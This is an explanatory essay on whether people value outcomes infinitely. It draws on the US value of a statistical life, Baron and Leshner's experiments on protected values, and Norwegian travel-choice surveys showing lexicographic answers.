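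Governments put a monetary value on reducing the risk of death when they decide how much to spend on safety. The value of a statistical life is the total a large group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that prevent one death among them on average. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

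The department's 2013 *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* took a value of $9.1 million for 2012 from recent empirical studies. Economists often estimate such values from the extra pay that workers receive in more dangerous jobs. The department has since raised the figure in line with prices and real incomes, assuming that a 1% rise in real incomes raises the value by 1% (an income elasticity of 1.0).

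On a scale where a dollar is worth 1, a person who fits the official figure gives avoiding death a weight W of 14.2 million, and would accept a one in 14.2 million risk of death for a dollar. If everybody valued survival infinitely, no finite sum would persuade anyone to take a riskier job. But workers may underestimate the dangers, which would make their pay weaker evidence of how they value their lives. And a person who refused any extra risk for money would avoid dangerous jobs, so they wouldn't be included in a study of the pay in those jobs. The official figure is good evidence that many people trade risk for money, but not that everybody would.

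It also doesn't mean that anybody would die for $14.2 million. Someone can refuse to die at any price and still put a finite weight on her life, because extra money may become less useful the more she has. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit to her, all the money she could ever use is worth at most a million units, and her life is worth 14.2 million. She would accept a tiny risk of death for a dollar, but she would not accept a risk above about 7% (1 million divided by 14.2 million) for any sum. Baron and Leshner allow for this when they argue that someone who accepts a trade at a low probability of loss should also accept it at a high one, "unless the utility of Y has a maximum", where Y is the benefit.

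Officials don't always put a price on lives. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes a January 2026 air pollution rule in which the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would stop giving a money value to the health effects its rules avoid while it considered other methods. The agency thought its previous figures had conveyed too much certainty. This decision didn't set the value of a life at either zero or infinity, although a New York Times headline declared that the agency had valued human life at "zero dollars".

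### Values that people say they won't trade

Lim and Baron observe that when researchers ask people how much money they would accept for a loss, many refuse to name any amount. Some economists call these answers protest responses, since the person may be objecting to the question. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca instead proposed that people hold some values as absolute and resist trading them for anything else, particularly money.

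Baron and Leshner define a protected value as one for which no amount of another good can make up for a loss, which is close to the idea of infinite utility. In their first experiment, they read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. On average, the students called 57% of the actions unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The students could then think of exceptions for about half of these actions, but withdrew only about a tenth of their absolute answers.

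Some of the exceptions people think of are consistent with an infinite value. Someone who puts saving forests above everything else can still cut down one forest to save two. In a later experiment with 63 people, most of the exceptions were trades of this kind, such as lives for lives or species for species.

A better test is whether the refusals survive when the harm becomes very unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine that they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a few stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the possible benefits from cheaper wheat to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Participants rated each combination of harm and benefit at 16 pairs of probabilities. They then answered a general question about each combination, and the researchers counted the value as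 protected if a participant wrote that the wheat was acceptable only with no harm, or not even then. The table gives the share of cases in which participants approved the wheat:

| Chance of harm | Protected value, benefit certain | Protected value, 10% chance of benefit | No protected value, benefit certain | No protected value, 10% chance of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 13% | 86% | 49% |
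| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 51% | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 1% | 34% | 13% |

When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in 10 million, participants accepted the risk in 43% of the cases in which they later said that no harm was acceptable. Taken at face value, these answers refute the infinite hypothesis for those participants. In the other 57%, they didn't approve the wheat even at this risk, the lowest offered. A firm refusal at that level fits an infinite value, but also any finite weight above 10 million, if the benefit is worth 1.

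Baron and Leshner point out that people may treat very low probabilities as "essentially zero". A participant who does this could regard the harm as infinitely bad and still approve the wheat. But rounding alone doesn't explain the table. A participant who rounded the chance of harm to zero would see no drawback to the wheat, so even a 10% chance of a benefit would be a reason to approve it. Yet approval fell from 43% to 13% when the benefit became that unlikely, so many participants seem to have weighed the benefit against the harm. The other possibility is that they rounded the risk to zero but had a minor objection to the wheat, such as a dislike of genetic engineering, which only a likely benefit could outweigh.

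The next experiment varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people about ten harms, including the extinction of a plant species, the loss of an unrecorded Native American language and the painful death of a dolphin in a tuna net. The chance of harm again ran from one in 10 million to one in 10, and the number of occurrences ran from 1 to 125. People with protected values accepted a one-in-10-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time. They also became less willing to accept the risk as the number of occurrences rose, even when the probability stayed the same. Someone who rounded a one-in-10-million chance to zero would have had no reason to care about the number of occurrences.

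The order of the questions also mattered. For protected values, people who rated the specific risks first accepted them about 36% of the time, compared with 18% for people who first stated their general values. Baron and Leshner found this hard to interpret, but suggest that some people may have refused the risks to be consistent with the absolute value they had just declared. The researchers call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", and stress that their results concern what people say, not how they behave.

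People can also refuse a tiny risk because they exaggerate it. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) begins with reactions to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which many people gave up flying or bought gas masks. When an outcome is frightening enough, people may react to it and pay little attention to its probability. Their refusals are then weaker evidence that they give the outcome a large weight, W. If somebody treats a one-in-10-million risk as if it were one in 1,000, refusing it for a benefit worth 1 implies only that W is above 1,000.

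Baron and Spranca proposed that protected values are rules about actions, so many of them may not be about outcomes. Ritov and Baron found support for this proposal in three experiments, reported in *Protected values and omission bias*. People with protected values were especially reluctant to cause harm by acting, compared with allowing it by doing nothing.

In one of Baron and Leshner's questions, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but would wipe out 2 other species downstream. An agent that puts preventing extinctions above everything else should open the dam, because 2 extinctions are better than 20. Across questions of this type, people with protected values tended to tolerate less harm from acting than other people did, though the correlation was modest. Someone who refuses to open the dam may be following the rule "never cause an extinction".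 We could still describe this person as valuing something infinitely, but outcome X would have to be "I haven't caused an extinction", and the survival of species would be one of the lesser values.

### Always choosing the cheapest or fastest trip

Transport planners often ask people to choose between imaginary trips that differ in price, travel time and other attributes, and use the answers to estimate what each attribute is worth. Some respondents always choose the trip that is best on one attribute, regardless of the others, as a lexicographic agent would. In *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007) used three Norwegian internet surveys from 2002 and 2003 to investigate why.

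Each survey divided its questions into blocks of six or nine choices. The researchers counted a person's answers as lexicographic if the person always picked the option that was best on the same attribute throughout a block.

| Group | People in the block (first block for the top three groups) | Lexicographic answers, by block | Most common attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car commuters | 313 | 21–24% | Travel time |
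| Public transport users in Oslo | 778 | 26–33% | Price |
| Bus passengers in Tønsberg | 307 | 22–30% | Price, avoiding a change of bus |
| Car drivers in Tønsberg | 423 | 41% | Parking fee |

Killi and her co-authors consider three explanations. The respondents may have a true lexicographic preference. They may give one attribute a large but finite weight, which economists describe as having steep indifference curves, and so be willing to trade only at a better rate than the survey offered. Or they may have looked at only one attribute to save effort.

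The offers were modest. In one example from the car survey, the first trip costs €1.80 and takes 33 minutes, while the second costs €2.26 and takes 27 minutes but comes with less traffic information. Ignoring the difference in information, someone who chooses the second trip pays 46 cents to save six minutes, which shows only that they value an hour at more than €4.60.

Most of the surveys' attributes had three levels: the respondent's usual level, 25% below it and 25% above it. For a trip that usually takes 30 minutes and costs €2, the highest possible price for saving time was €1 for 7.5 minutes, or €8 an hour. If nothing else differed, anyone who valued an hour at more than €8 would choose the faster trip every time, just like someone who valued speed infinitely. Widening both ranges by the same percentage wouldn't distinguish them, because the price difference and the time saved would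 grow in proportion. The researchers would have to widen only the range of prices.

The respondents' other answers suggest that most of them weren't just saving effort. Before making their choices, they had rated how much the difference between the best and worst levels of each attribute mattered. Among car commuters, 77% of lexicographic answers came from people who had rated the difference in the attribute they later followed "very important", compared with 42% for people who traded. Among bus passengers, the figures were 72% and 39%. If people had taken shortcuts because they were tired, lexicographic answers should have become more common in later blocks, but they didn't. Killi and colleagues couldn't rule out that some people took shortcuts in the first block while learning the task.

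These ratings don't distinguish a large finite weight from an infinite one, since people would rate the attribute as very important in either case. Two other results favour a finite weight. Commuters with higher incomes were more likely to always choose the fastest trip, and public transport users in Oslo with lower incomes were more likely to always choose the cheapest. We would expect this if people were weighing time against money, because a given sum matters less to someone who has more of it. These results aren't conclusive, because rich and poor people could also have different absolute priorities.

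In the Oslo survey, price appeared in all three blocks, so anyone who put a low price above everything else should have chosen the cheapest trip throughout. About 24% of respondents always chose the cheapest trip in the first block, but only 5.8% did in all three. Most of the people who looked lexicographic at first must therefore have later chosen a more expensive trip at least once, or answered that they didn't know. In the car survey, 8.3% chose the fastest trip in every block. Their choices are consistent with an infinite value of time, but also with any finite value above the rates the survey offered.

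Killi and colleagues conclude that steep indifference curves and narrow ranges were the main cause of lexicographic answers. They acknowledge they could have tested this more directly by giving different groups different ranges. They also cite earlier studies indicating that more people may trade when researchers return with a better offer. For the 30-minute trip, a researcher could ask the people who always chose speed whether they would accept a journey 7.5 minutes longer to save €5. Anyone who agreed would value an hour at no more than €40.
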